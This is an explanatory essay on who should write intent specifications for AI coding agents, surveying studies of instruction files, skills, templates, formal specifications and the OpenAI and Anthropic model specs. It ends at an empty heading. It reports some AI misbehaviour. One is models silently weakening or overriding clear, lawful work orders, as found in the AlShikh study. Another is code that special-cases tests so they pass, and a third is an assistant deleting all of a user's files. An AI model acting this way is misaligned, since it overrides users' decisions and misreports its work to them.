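# Who should write the intent specification when AI agents act for users

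## What is an intent specification, and who could write it?

A user asks an AI system for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns [1,3,4]. Both fit the request. Lahiri (2026) reports in *Intent Formalization* that a language model will typically write the first program, and shows how a user who meant the second could have made that clear with a postcondition, a condition that must hold once a program has run. In this case, the postcondition is that a number is in the output if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. [1,3,4] meets this condition, but [1,2,3,4] does not, because it includes 2, which occurs twice in the input.

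The outputs [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] also satisfy the postcondition, because it settles little beyond the point in dispute and leaves open both the order of the output and whether elements can repeat.

An intent specification is any statement of what a user wants that an AI agent works from. It can be a prompt, a document, a set of tests or a file of standing rules. The user can write it, the agent can infer it, or the two can write it together. Who writes it matters most now for coding agents, which read a code base, edit files, run commands and test their own work, often for long stretches without human input.

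### Intent, specification, plan and implementation

Intent is what the user means, and it exists only in the user's head. The specification is whatever part of that intent someone has written down. A plan is a proposed way to carry it out, such as which files to change and in what order, and the implementation is the resulting program. Requirements engineering uses "specification" more narrowly. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page, which follows a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, defines a requirement as an expression of what the customer desires, and a specification as something a programmer can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement. A one-line prompt is closer to a requirement by these definitions, but agents routinely work from such prompts, so the wider sense of "specification" is more useful here.

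A plan constrains an agent less than one might expect. *Waypoint* (2026) cites an analysis of 16,991 runs of programming agents in which the agents frequently departed from their plans. Good plans helped them resolve more issues, but poor plans led to worse results than no plan.

Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. The gap can arise because the code doesn't do what the specification requires, which is an ordinary bug. It can also arise because the specification doesn't capture the user's intent, in which case code that meets the specification can still be wrong. The duplicates program has the second problem, so debugging it against the user's words would not reveal the error.

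The usual cause is an underspecified instruction, one that several results would satisfy, including some the user doesn't want. Richter and Papadakis (2026) formalize this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. A task description *d* admits a set of feasible programs {P₁, P₂, …}, only one of which is the intended program P*. Context can shrink the set. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of the words, from underspecification, which also depends on everything else the agent can see. For example, "Remove duplicates" is no longer underspecified if the surrounding code plainly needs one copy of each number.

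A description can leave some things open without harm. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, arrange descriptions on a "ladder of specification". At one end the speaker truly does not mind, as with "any reasonable color scheme". Further along, the speaker has a definite result in mind and expects the listener to work it out, or trusts the listener's judgement, as when a manager tells an engineer to handle a deployment. There are also latent preferences, which speakers discover only when they see a result they dislike. These are awkward for any theory of who should write the specification, because nobody, including the user, could have written them down at the outset.

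*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) proposes giving a specification to two engineers, or two independent language models, and treating any difference in the visible behaviour of their programs as a sign of ambiguity. Richter and Papadakis sampled repeatedly from single models and found that agreement between a model's attempts proves little. Three models, all since superseded, produced the same wrong program every time in over 3% of tasks on HumanEval, 11% on MBPP and 32% on LiveCodeBench, all public sets of short programming problems. Some of those failures, especially on the harder LiveCodeBench, may be plain errors and not misreadings. The better evidence comes from task descriptions that the researchers deliberately made vague or incomplete, where the rate on MBPP passed 50%.

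The effect of an unclear specification also depends on which part is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares full task descriptions with versions that omit or blur the goal, the context or the constraints. Without a clear goal, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to request information. Without clear context, agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and succeeded no more often. Without clear constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. A missing constraint is therefore the easiest omission to overlook, because agents still complete the task almost as often.

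### What each form can settle

A prompt takes the least effort to write and can be about anything. It also leaves the most for the agent to fill in, and its instructions can be lost in a long session. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that when a conversation outgrows the model's working memory, the software condenses it into a summary and may drop detailed early instructions.

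One remedy is a standing instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent reads at the start of every session. According to the AGENTS.md site, over 60,000 open-source projects use the format, which has no required fields, and the user's chat prompt takes priority over the file. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) gives a good example of what to include. The file for Kubo, a Go project, tells agents to run `make build` instead of the standard `go build`, which would omit settings the project needs. An experienced Go programmer could get that wrong. Such a file can cover what stays the same from task to task, but it can't specify the current task. It also can't guarantee that the agent will comply. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides,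 a user needs a permission setting or a hook, which is a script that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work.

A requirements document can include reasons and exclusions, and spec-driven tools build their workflow around one. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers list non-goals beside goals, and that one writes a "change contract" naming the files the agent may edit and what it must leave alone. But as Lahiri points out, the document is still informal prose, so no program can check the code against it mechanically.

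Tests can do that, one input at a time. A test requiring [1,3,4] for the list above rules out the program that keeps one copy of each number, but a program that deletes every 2 would still pass. Tests also cover only some of what a user cares about. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that records each design decision as a test, and acknowledges that the tool can capture only decisions with testable behaviour.

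A runtime contract, such as the postcondition for the duplicates program, applies to every input, but the computer checks it only when the program runs, so a violation stays hidden until some input triggers it. If the specification is written in formal logic, in a language such as Dafny or Verus, a program called a verifier can prove, without running the code, that it meets the specification for all possible inputs. Some systems can also generate the code from the specification. Lahiri describes one, 3DGen, that produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats this way.

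No proof can establish that the formula matches the intent. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, but it did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

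Greater precision can also make a specification longer. Wagner and colleagues measure how tightly a task constrains its output by a quantity σ, in bits. It is zero if any output would do, and rises to H(Y), the output's full information content, if only one exact result is acceptable. A natural-language description needs at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ is the overhead of using a general-purpose language for a specialised subject. A formal description needs H(Y) + R bits however loose the task is, where R is the formal language's redundancy. The natural-language description must therefore be longer once σ exceeds H(Y) + R − Δ, which is possible only if Δ is larger than R. In that case, loose tasks favour prose, and sufficiently exacting ones favour code or logic. The argument considers only length, not the years it may take someone to learn to write the shorter version.

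### From author to supervisor

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. Anthropic's guide describes the agent as working in a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. It uses each result to choose the next step, and a single request can lead to dozens of actions. The user can interrupt at any point but does not have to watch.

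When OpenAI's Codex model appeared in 2021, Lahiri recalls, AI coding tools suggested a line or a small block, and the developer reviewed each suggestion before accepting it. Developers had the intent in mind as they reviewed, so they were more likely to catch a wrong reading of "duplicates". Agents now write, test and debug entire features, and the human, in Lahiri's words, has gone from "author" to "supervisor". People who vibe code, accepting generated code with little or no review, are closer to consumers.

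The change was quick. Truell writes in *The third era of AI software development* that the code editor Cursor had about 2.5 times as many autocomplete users as agent users in March 2025. By February 2026, it had twice as many agent users as autocomplete users. Truell runs the company and is describing its own customers, but the trend extends beyond them. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

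Park and colleagues explain why this puts more weight on the specification. They watched 19 experienced developers work with agents and compared their work with Thomas Sheridan's older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. In that model, the supervisor plans, then translates the plan into commands for the machine. With coding agents, the second step was often unnecessary because the developers wrote the plan in ordinary language and the agent acted on it directly. Any vagueness in the plan therefore carries over into the agent's work. One participant observed that a plan never captures all of the intent, and that the agent fills in some of the rest with guesses that become visible only at review.

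### Six jobs

Writing a specification involves setting the goal and drafting the text, and people already divide these tasks with agents, sometimes without intending to. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had a week to build an application with coding agents. The course followed a method in which the human owns the specification and the agent writes the code, but agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications, some of them from a prompt of a few words. The students set the goal but left most of the drafting to agents, and they still credited themselves with half of the ideas. The percentage may not carry over to professional work, because the deadline was short and the required size of 100,000 lines was unrealistic.

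At least six jobs can go to different parties: setting the goal, drafting the specification, filling its gaps, approving it, deciding which actions the agent may take, and judging when the work is complete.

Filling gaps is the job people most often hand to the agent without noticing. *Aporia* reports that when requirements are unclear, programmers ordinarily leave design decisions to the agent without saying so. *OSFoundry* (2026), a system for building operating systems with agents, makes this job explicit. Its specification agent studies the code, asks the developer about anything still unresolved, and drafts a plan and a specification only after the two agree on an interpretation.

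Permission is separate from the goal. The developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) decided before a task began whether to delegate it, which model to use and how much autonomy to grant. In Claude Code, the user chooses a permission mode. In the default mode of recent versions, a classifier, which is a second automated system, reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Claude Code can undo the agent's file edits but not its effects on remote databases or live services, so a user who doesn't care how the code looks may still reasonably care which actions are permitted.

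Users can also hand off the job of judging completion separately. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* sorts ways of running an agent by what the user hands off. In the simplest, the agent decides when it has finished and the user checks the result. In another, the user sets a condition, such as a page-quality score of at least 90 within five tries, and an evaluator model sends the agent back to work until it meets the condition or runs out of tries.

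The three candidate answers to the question of who should write the specification assign these jobs roughly as follows.

| Job | The user writes it | The agent infers it | They write it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | User | User, often in a sentence | User, perhaps revised in discussion |
| Drafting | User | Agent, possibly with no written draft | Either drafts, the other revises |
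| Filling gaps | User, in advance | Agent, from code, context and convention | Agent raises them, user settles them |
| Approving | User, by writing it | No separate step before work starts | User, by accepting the draft |
| Permitting actions | User's rules and settings | Harness defaults and agent's judgement | User's settings, plus limits set in the plan |
| Judging completion | User's tests or review | Agent's own checks, then any user review | Criteria agreed beforehand |

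The columns differ most on drafting and gaps. The last two rows show only typical arrangements, since a user can insist on approving each command or let the agent run unsupervised, regardless of how much of the specification they wrote.

Under the first answer, the user supplies the postcondition for the list of integers, or at least an example that rules out the wrong reading. Under the second, the agent looks at the code that will use the list and picks whichever reading fits. Under the third, the agent shows the user [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4] and asks which is right.

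## Should the user write the specification alone?

The basic argument for having the user write the specification is that the user knows what they want. The user who wanted [1,3,4] from the list of integers, for example, knew something the agent could not have learned from the request.

*The Intent Debt* (Osmani, 2026) extends the case from single requests to whole code bases. It uses software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's model, which divides the problems that build up in a software project into three kinds of debt. Technical debt is code that has become hard to change. Cognitive debt is the gap between how much code exists and how much of it people understand. Intent debt is the lack of any written record of the goals, constraints and reasons behind the system. An agent can untangle code and explain how it works, but it can't recover a reason that nobody recorded.

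Osmani gives the example of a program that waits 300 milliseconds before it reacts to input. A designer may have chosen that figure deliberately, it may have come from a benchmark, or someone may have typed it once and never looked at it again. The code would be identical in all three cases, so an agent that explains the number is guessing, though it may sound confident. Human colleagues pick up such reasons over months of conversation. An agent starts most sessions without them, so a team faces the same gaps again in every session and with every agent it runs.

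The argument is convincing that the information has to come from the user. It gives less support for having the user draft the text, because the user could explain the reasons in conversation and let an agent write them down. Osmani also accepts that no specification can list every decision in a program, and asks people to record only the reasons behind choices where a mistake would have serious consequences.

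### What it costs to write everything down

Writing a specification takes time, but so does correcting work that came from a vague request. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly defines the right amount of specification as the amount that minimizes total effort. On that view, a user should stop writing when another hour spent on the specification would save less than an hour of correction.

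How much detail is worth specifying depends on the work. For a small, self-contained task, the essay recommends a goal, a few examples, some non-goals and clear acceptance criteria. Data conversions and similar routine work justify more detail because their results are easy to test. Exploratory work justifies less, and the user does better to set limits than to describe outcomes. Chains of agents need the most detail because each agent treats the previous one's misreading as fact. The essay doesn't measure these tradeoffs, so it can help users think about how much to specify but can't be used to calculate the amount.

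More text can also do harm past a certain length. Models become less reliable as their input grows, and if an old design document contradicts the current code, the agent may try to follow both. O'Reilly advises deleting the detailed build plan once the code and tests exist, and keeping what code expresses badly, such as business reasons, non-goals and safety constraints.

Users also don't know all their requirements in advance, as Wagner and colleagues' account of latent preferences shows. Many struggle to write requirements that anyone could check. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected coding tasks from smaller open-source projects. Many of the written requests were too imprecise to test, and some had no description at all, although the people who filed them presumably knew what they wanted.

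### Instruction files by developers and by models

Developers write some standing instruction files and agents generate others, so the two kinds can be compared directly. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents on two sets of Python tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from 11 popular repositories. None of these repositories had an instruction file, so the agents worked either without one or with one that a model had generated using the agent maker's recommended command. The second set had 138 tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had already added a file, so the agents could also be tested with the developers' version. Each agent attempted each task once per condition and succeeded if its change passed all the tests.

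| Success rate (%) | SWE-bench Lite: no file | SWE-bench Lite: model's file | 12 repositories: no file | 12 repositories: model's file | 12 repositories: developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
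| Mean | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| Mean cost per task | $0.48 | $0.57 | $0.46 | $0.56 | $0.55 |

Neither model-written nor developer-written files changed the success rate significantly compared with no file. Both raised costs, model-written files by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and developer-written files by about 19%. The success rate was about 4 percentage points higher with developer-written files than with model-written ones, which Gloaguen and colleagues report as a relative gain of 7%. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the p-value is 0.038 and a strict correction for four comparisons would require a value below 0.0125. Claude Code did worse with either kind of file than with none.

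The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, the agents used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never did. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But the code base overviews in many of the files did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

The generated files seem to have added so little because they repeated documentation the agents could read for themselves. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the repositories and ran three of the agents again, the model-written files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file therefore seems useful mainly as a substitute for missing documentation. This fits Osmani's argument that teams shouldn't generate AGENTS.md automatically, because a generated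 file describes the code and they need a record of what they intend the code to do.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026), a smaller experiment, also found no measurable benefit from context files. Khatri ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories, for a total of 288 runs. The results rule out an effect larger than 10 to 15 points, but not a smaller one. When the agents failed, the usual cause was poor design or wiring, which a file about the repository could not have fixed.

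Both experiments measure whether the code passes tests, but an instruction file often covers other things, such as conventions and prohibited actions. *AM-Bench* found that omitting constraints barely affected completion but greatly reduced compliance. A developer's file could similarly affect compliance without changing any figure in the table. In the 138-task set, a file also had less to add, because a model with access to the true solution had already rewritten every task description in detail.

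### Skills by people and by models

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent can load when a task calls for it. It describes how to do a kind of work, and the prompt gives the particular goal. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. Contributors drew the skills from public repositories or their own experience, and the rules excluded any skill that gave away the answer to a particular task. These curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness.

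For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skills. In one session, the model studied the task and wrote the skills without solving it. In a fresh session, it then attempted the task with only those skills to help.

| Change in pass rate (points) | Curated skills | Model's own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
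| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

The benchmark's design favours the curated skills, so this result is weaker evidence for human authors than it appears. Li and colleagues chose these skills from the top quarter of public skills by quality. They average 10.1 out of 12 on the benchmark's quality scale, against 6.2 for public skills in general. Li and colleagues also rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so some of the gain comes from the selection of tasks.

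The models' losses also have mixed causes. Some of the generated skills contained confident errors, but in other cases the second session never found the skills it had. The average loss was smaller, at 1.3 points, in an earlier version of the benchmark that covered 86 tasks and seven combinations (*SoK*, 2026). *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the model writes its skills after seeing the task and uses them immediately, so the comparison does not show how well it could build a reusable library in advance.

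*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) let a model revise the skills it wrote. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a pass rate of 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with skills it wrote in one attempt, and 56.4% with human-curated skills. An agent built on the same model then tried out draft skills, diagnosed the failures and wrote up to four improved candidates for each skill, while a separate reviewer rejected empty changes. With the revised skills, the pass rate rose to 60.7%.

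So a model can write better skills than the human-curated ones if it can test them. The curated skills were still clearly better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, while the model's revised skills were far better in mathematics, software engineering and media work. The method also needs an automatic check that scores each attempt, so somebody must already have specified what success means in a form that a program can apply.

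### What users leave out when they write alone

If users do write the specification, what they include matters more than whether they follow a template. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (November 2026) reported an experiment with 72 people who had taken a course in requirements engineering. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write a Python program that either suggests meeting times or decides whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. The task descriptions left a good deal open. The description of the meeting program, for example, refers to "typical working hours" without giving them.

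A third of the participants could start prompting immediately. Another third first filled in a basic template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a longer template that also covered invariants (properties that must always hold), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

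| Required before prompting | Mean tests failed, of 33 | Invariant tests failed | Tests failed through unsupported assumptions | Predicted minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.5 | 92.7% | 58.3% | +22.8 points |
| Basic template | 19.7 | 85.4% | 49.5% | +5.7 points |
| Full template | 11.4 | 31.5% | 23.6% | −22.2 points |

The basic template reduced failures by 8.7%, and the full one by 47.2%. Participants who had written nothing greatly overestimated the quality of their programs, while those who had completed the full template underestimated it.

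In the simple comparison, the groups differ by a large and statistically significant margin. In a model that adjusts for the task, the full template still roughly halves expected failures, but the result is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). Participants also used GPT-4o, an old model, through chat, so a current agent might fill more of the gaps correctly.

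Even with the full template, participants' programs failed a third of the tests on average, and only one of the 24 people who used it produced a program that passed them all. This is some evidence that trained users miss requirements, although the tests also make the task harder than it would be for a real user. Onagh and Nayebi wrote the tests from the task description and "plausible domain rules", so a participant who chose different but sensible working hours could fail. Participants also forgot to use some of what they had written. Those with the full template carried about 60% of its elements into their prompts, and those with the basic template carried 45%.

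Programs did better when their specifications included invariants, forbidden behaviour and functional requirements, and worse when they included acceptance criteria. Dropping acceptance criteria on this basis would be a mistake. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that these criteria appear more often in harder specifications. More simply, the association may only reflect which template a participant received, because the basic template has a field for acceptance criteria and the full one, as printed, does not.

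### Formal specifications by experts and by models

Few users can write a formal specification, but models already compare well with experts at this task. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 164 short problems in HumanEval, with specifications written in the language of Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Researchers with years of experience in theorem proving took several person-weeks to write a specification for every problem. Six models wrote their specifications from the problem description and a reference program.

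A specification counted as valid if Gemini 3 Pro Preview could prove that it accepted every correct example (about 756 per problem) and could not prove that it accepted any of ten incorrect ones. The models together and the researchers both produced valid specifications for 29 problems, while only the models did so for another 30 and only the researchers for another 21. The prover showed that the two specifications were equivalent for 9 of the 29 shared problems.

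The totals are a limited measure of how well people and models write specifications. A correct specification fails this test whenever the prover can't find the proof. Experts had reviewed all 164 of the human specifications, so 50 is probably a large undercount of the correct ones. Some of the difference between the lists may reflect which style of specification the prover could handle. The total of 59 also combines results from six models, and the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reached 46.

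The models were also given the reference program, so there was no doubt about what the user meant. They only had to translate that intent into logic, and many of their failures were specifications that Rocq could not compile. The experiment therefore shows that a model can take over much of the expert's work in writing a formula once the intent is clear, but it gives no evidence that a model can discover the intent.

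### A specification with no human author

A user can instead have a language model write the specification, as Martin Monperrus did for a coding agent in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*. The 926-word specification covered the command-line interface, how the agent handles conversations and errors, and the loop in which it calls tools and reads the results. Monperrus told Claude Code to implement the specification in a single Python file, and it produced a working agent that needed no manual edits. He then gave the new agent the same specification and instruction, and it produced another working agent.

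Monperrus concludes that engineers should review and maintain the specification, since they can regenerate the code from it. Monperrus recommends a limit of 1,500 words, with each sentence describing what the program does, not how. An engineer can read the 926-word version in under five minutes, so even someone who wrote none of it can realistically review it. Monperrus acknowledges that the method works only with recent models and may not scale, although one company, StrongDM, has published a specification of about 34,900 words for the same kind of use.

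The experiment is a weak test of whether a model can capture what a user wants, because it involved no user with specific preferences. Monperrus checked both agents by hand against the specification, and any reasonable coding agent would have been acceptable. The task was loose by Wagner and colleagues' measure, so a short description was enough.

A coding agent is also a familiar kind of program. The model that writes the specification and the model that implements it have probably learned the same conventions from public examples, so the implementing model can fill in what the specification leaves out. The experiment did not include a run in which Claude Code built a coding agent without the 926-word specification, which would have shown how much the specification contributed.

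SkillsBench gives some support to this explanation. Curated skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model's training covers each field. So for a familiar program, a user can leave out the ordinary features and concentrate on how the program should differ from the usual one. In the duplicates example, only the user who meant the less usual reading needed to add anything.

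### Authorship, length and quality

In the experiments that favour human authors, the conditions compared differ in more than who wrote the text. Curated skills make the agent's input longer, and Li and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so they can't rule out that some of the benefit comes from the extra context. Extra context is unlikely to be the main cause, because compact and standard-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise found no relation between the length of an instruction file and success. In the explicitness experiment, the full template still helped after Onagh and Nayebi controlled for the number and length of prompts, but they could not separate the effect of the text from that of having to think the problem through before coding.

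Neither comparison isolates the effect of who wrote the skills, because the skills also differed in quality. In the first, the human-curated skills were better than most skills that people write, while the models' first attempts were untested. In the second, a model's skills outperformed the human-curated ones once it could test and revise them, but the human-curated skills had not gone through the same process.

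One experiment separates knowledge of the intent from skill in writing it down. Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the human-written issue reports in SWE-bench tasks with descriptions that a model wrote after seeing the actual fix. With no instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. People who report bugs often don't know what the fix will be, and a description based on the fix may hint at it. The model's descriptions were more useful because it had information about the intended result that it could not have worked out from the original reports.

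These results support Osmani's view of where intent comes from and weaken the case for making the user write the specification alone. Users have to supply whatever a model cannot learn from the code, its documentation and common practice. When the model has that information, the experiments give little reason to require the user to draft the specification too.

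## Can the agent infer what the user left out?

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes how a sensible instruction can go wrong. An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's request logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a module that simply pays again will charge customers twice. The owner never asked for a single charge per order but would plainly want one, and an agent that read the logs could discover the problem before anyone was charged twice.

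Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user wants, not as the objective itself. If the instruction were the objective, the agent would be finished once the module retried payments. Treating it as evidence means the agent must also consider anything else that bears on the owner's wishes, including the logs, the existing tests and the way shops normally work. How much users need to write therefore depends on how well agents can combine this evidence.

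### Assistance games and inverse reward design

The idea is older than language-model agents. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it as a game between a human and a robot, a type now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is a set of parameters representing what the human values. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible θ, and updates it by observing the human's actions. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither is an explicit goal of the game.

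An instruction is one of the human's actions, so it is evidence about θ rather than θ itself. How much it reveals depends on who gives it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's update depends on both the action it saw and the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done with other goals. For a coding agent, silence about edge cases is therefore informative if the user normally lists them, but means very little if the user writes one-line requests.

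*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies similar reasoning to an objective that somebody has written down. A designer writes a proxy reward, r̃, with a particular training environment in mind. The robot does not simply maximize r̃ wherever it goes. It uses r̃ to infer a probability distribution over the true reward, r:

P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r) × P(r)

The term P(r̃ | r) is the probability that a designer who wants r would write r̃. It rests on the assumption, stated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), that designers are likely to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. A written reward is therefore good evidence of what its designer wants in the situations they had in mind, but weak evidence of what they want in others. The robot can tell that it doesn't know the true reward in situations where the remaining candidates for r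 differ, and it can plan to avoid those situations.

The shop owner's request fits this pattern. The owner was presumably thinking of payments that had failed, and it is right to retry those. The request is weak evidence of what the owner wants done with payments that succeeded without a reply, because the owner wasn't thinking of them. An agent that reasoned this way would find out whether the first payment had succeeded before charging again.

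An assistance game assumes that the human knows the objective, and inverse reward design assumes that the designer knows it at least implicitly. This assumption fits the shop owner less well. The owner knows that customers should pay once but lacks a fact about the payment system, and so can't state the requirement that follows from it. Liu and colleagues build their experiment around users like this, who could not supply the missing requirement even if the agent asked.

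### A worked update

The request to "remove duplicates" from a list of integers is simple enough to put numbers on. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the usual reading, which keeps one copy of each number, and 0.2 to the reading that deletes every repeated number and turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,3,4]. It then finds a test elsewhere in the project, which checks that a report lists only those customer numbers that occur exactly once. A project could contain such a test under either reading, but suppose it is five times likelier if the user means the less usual one. Only the ratio matters, so the two likelihoods can enter Bayes' rule as 5 and 1:

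(0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 1 / 1.8 ≈ 0.56

The odds in favour of the less usual reading have risen from 1:4 to 5:4. It is now the better guess, but an agent that acted on it would still be wrong in 44% of such cases. Whether the agent should act or ask the user depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with the inconvenience of a question.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 25/29, or about 0.86. A second test copied from the first would add almost nothing. Evidence that is equally likely under both readings has a ratio of 1, so any amount of it alone would leave the probability at 0.2.

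This calculation is a standard for judging an inference, but it doesn't describe how a language model makes one. The agent may fail because it never finds the test, or because it finds the test but gives it too little weight.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to read instructions

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says they should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content to change, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal.

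Askell and Carlsmith also distinguish the immediate request from the user's final goals and from "background desiderata", the standards a user holds but might never think to mention. A model asked to fix one bug should point out any others it notices, because the user's final goal is for the whole program to work, but it should not necessarily fix them. It should also keep to the programming language already in use without being told, because that is a background standard.

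Their example for coding agents is a user who asks for edits "so the tests don't fail". If the model can't find a good general solution, it should tell the user instead of writing code that special-cases the tests to pass them. They add that the model should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also count unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault.

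OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed misunderstanding among the ways a model could cause harm, and gave the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

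Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that deals most directly with inference. OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in the cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides" what a person wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and it can raise these points, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's decision as a decision the user has made.

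Anthropic and OpenAI would want much the same thing in the shop owner's case. A single charge per order is a background standard in Anthropic's terms, and by OpenAI's test, the owner would want it after learning what the logs contain. But Askell and Carlsmith sort the user's wishes into layers and call for different conduct with each, while OpenAI asks what the user would think with more information and then leaves the decision to the user.

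OpenAI's rule is harder to apply to an agent that works alone for hours. An agent that adds a check for earlier charges is acting on what it predicts the shop owner would decide. That seems acceptable because practically every owner would decide the same way, but the passage doesn't make clear what the agent should do when users would differ. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the document's new examples have such obvious answers that they give no guidance on hard cases.

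Models also fall short of these documents. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) found that some models often read instructions too liberally. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear work orders, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or changed an instruction without flagging it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon the highest at 13.8%.

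Because the orders were clear, these changes were overrides, not inferences. Anthropic's constitution says a model should avoid delivering a watered-down version of a task without explanation, yet Anthropic's models did this most. The percentages depend on AlShikh's view of which orders were clear and which changes mattered. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's overrides, the model acknowledged substituting its own judgement in about three-quarters of them. That is weak evidence about the cause, since a challenged model may simply agree with the user.

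### TiGanEval

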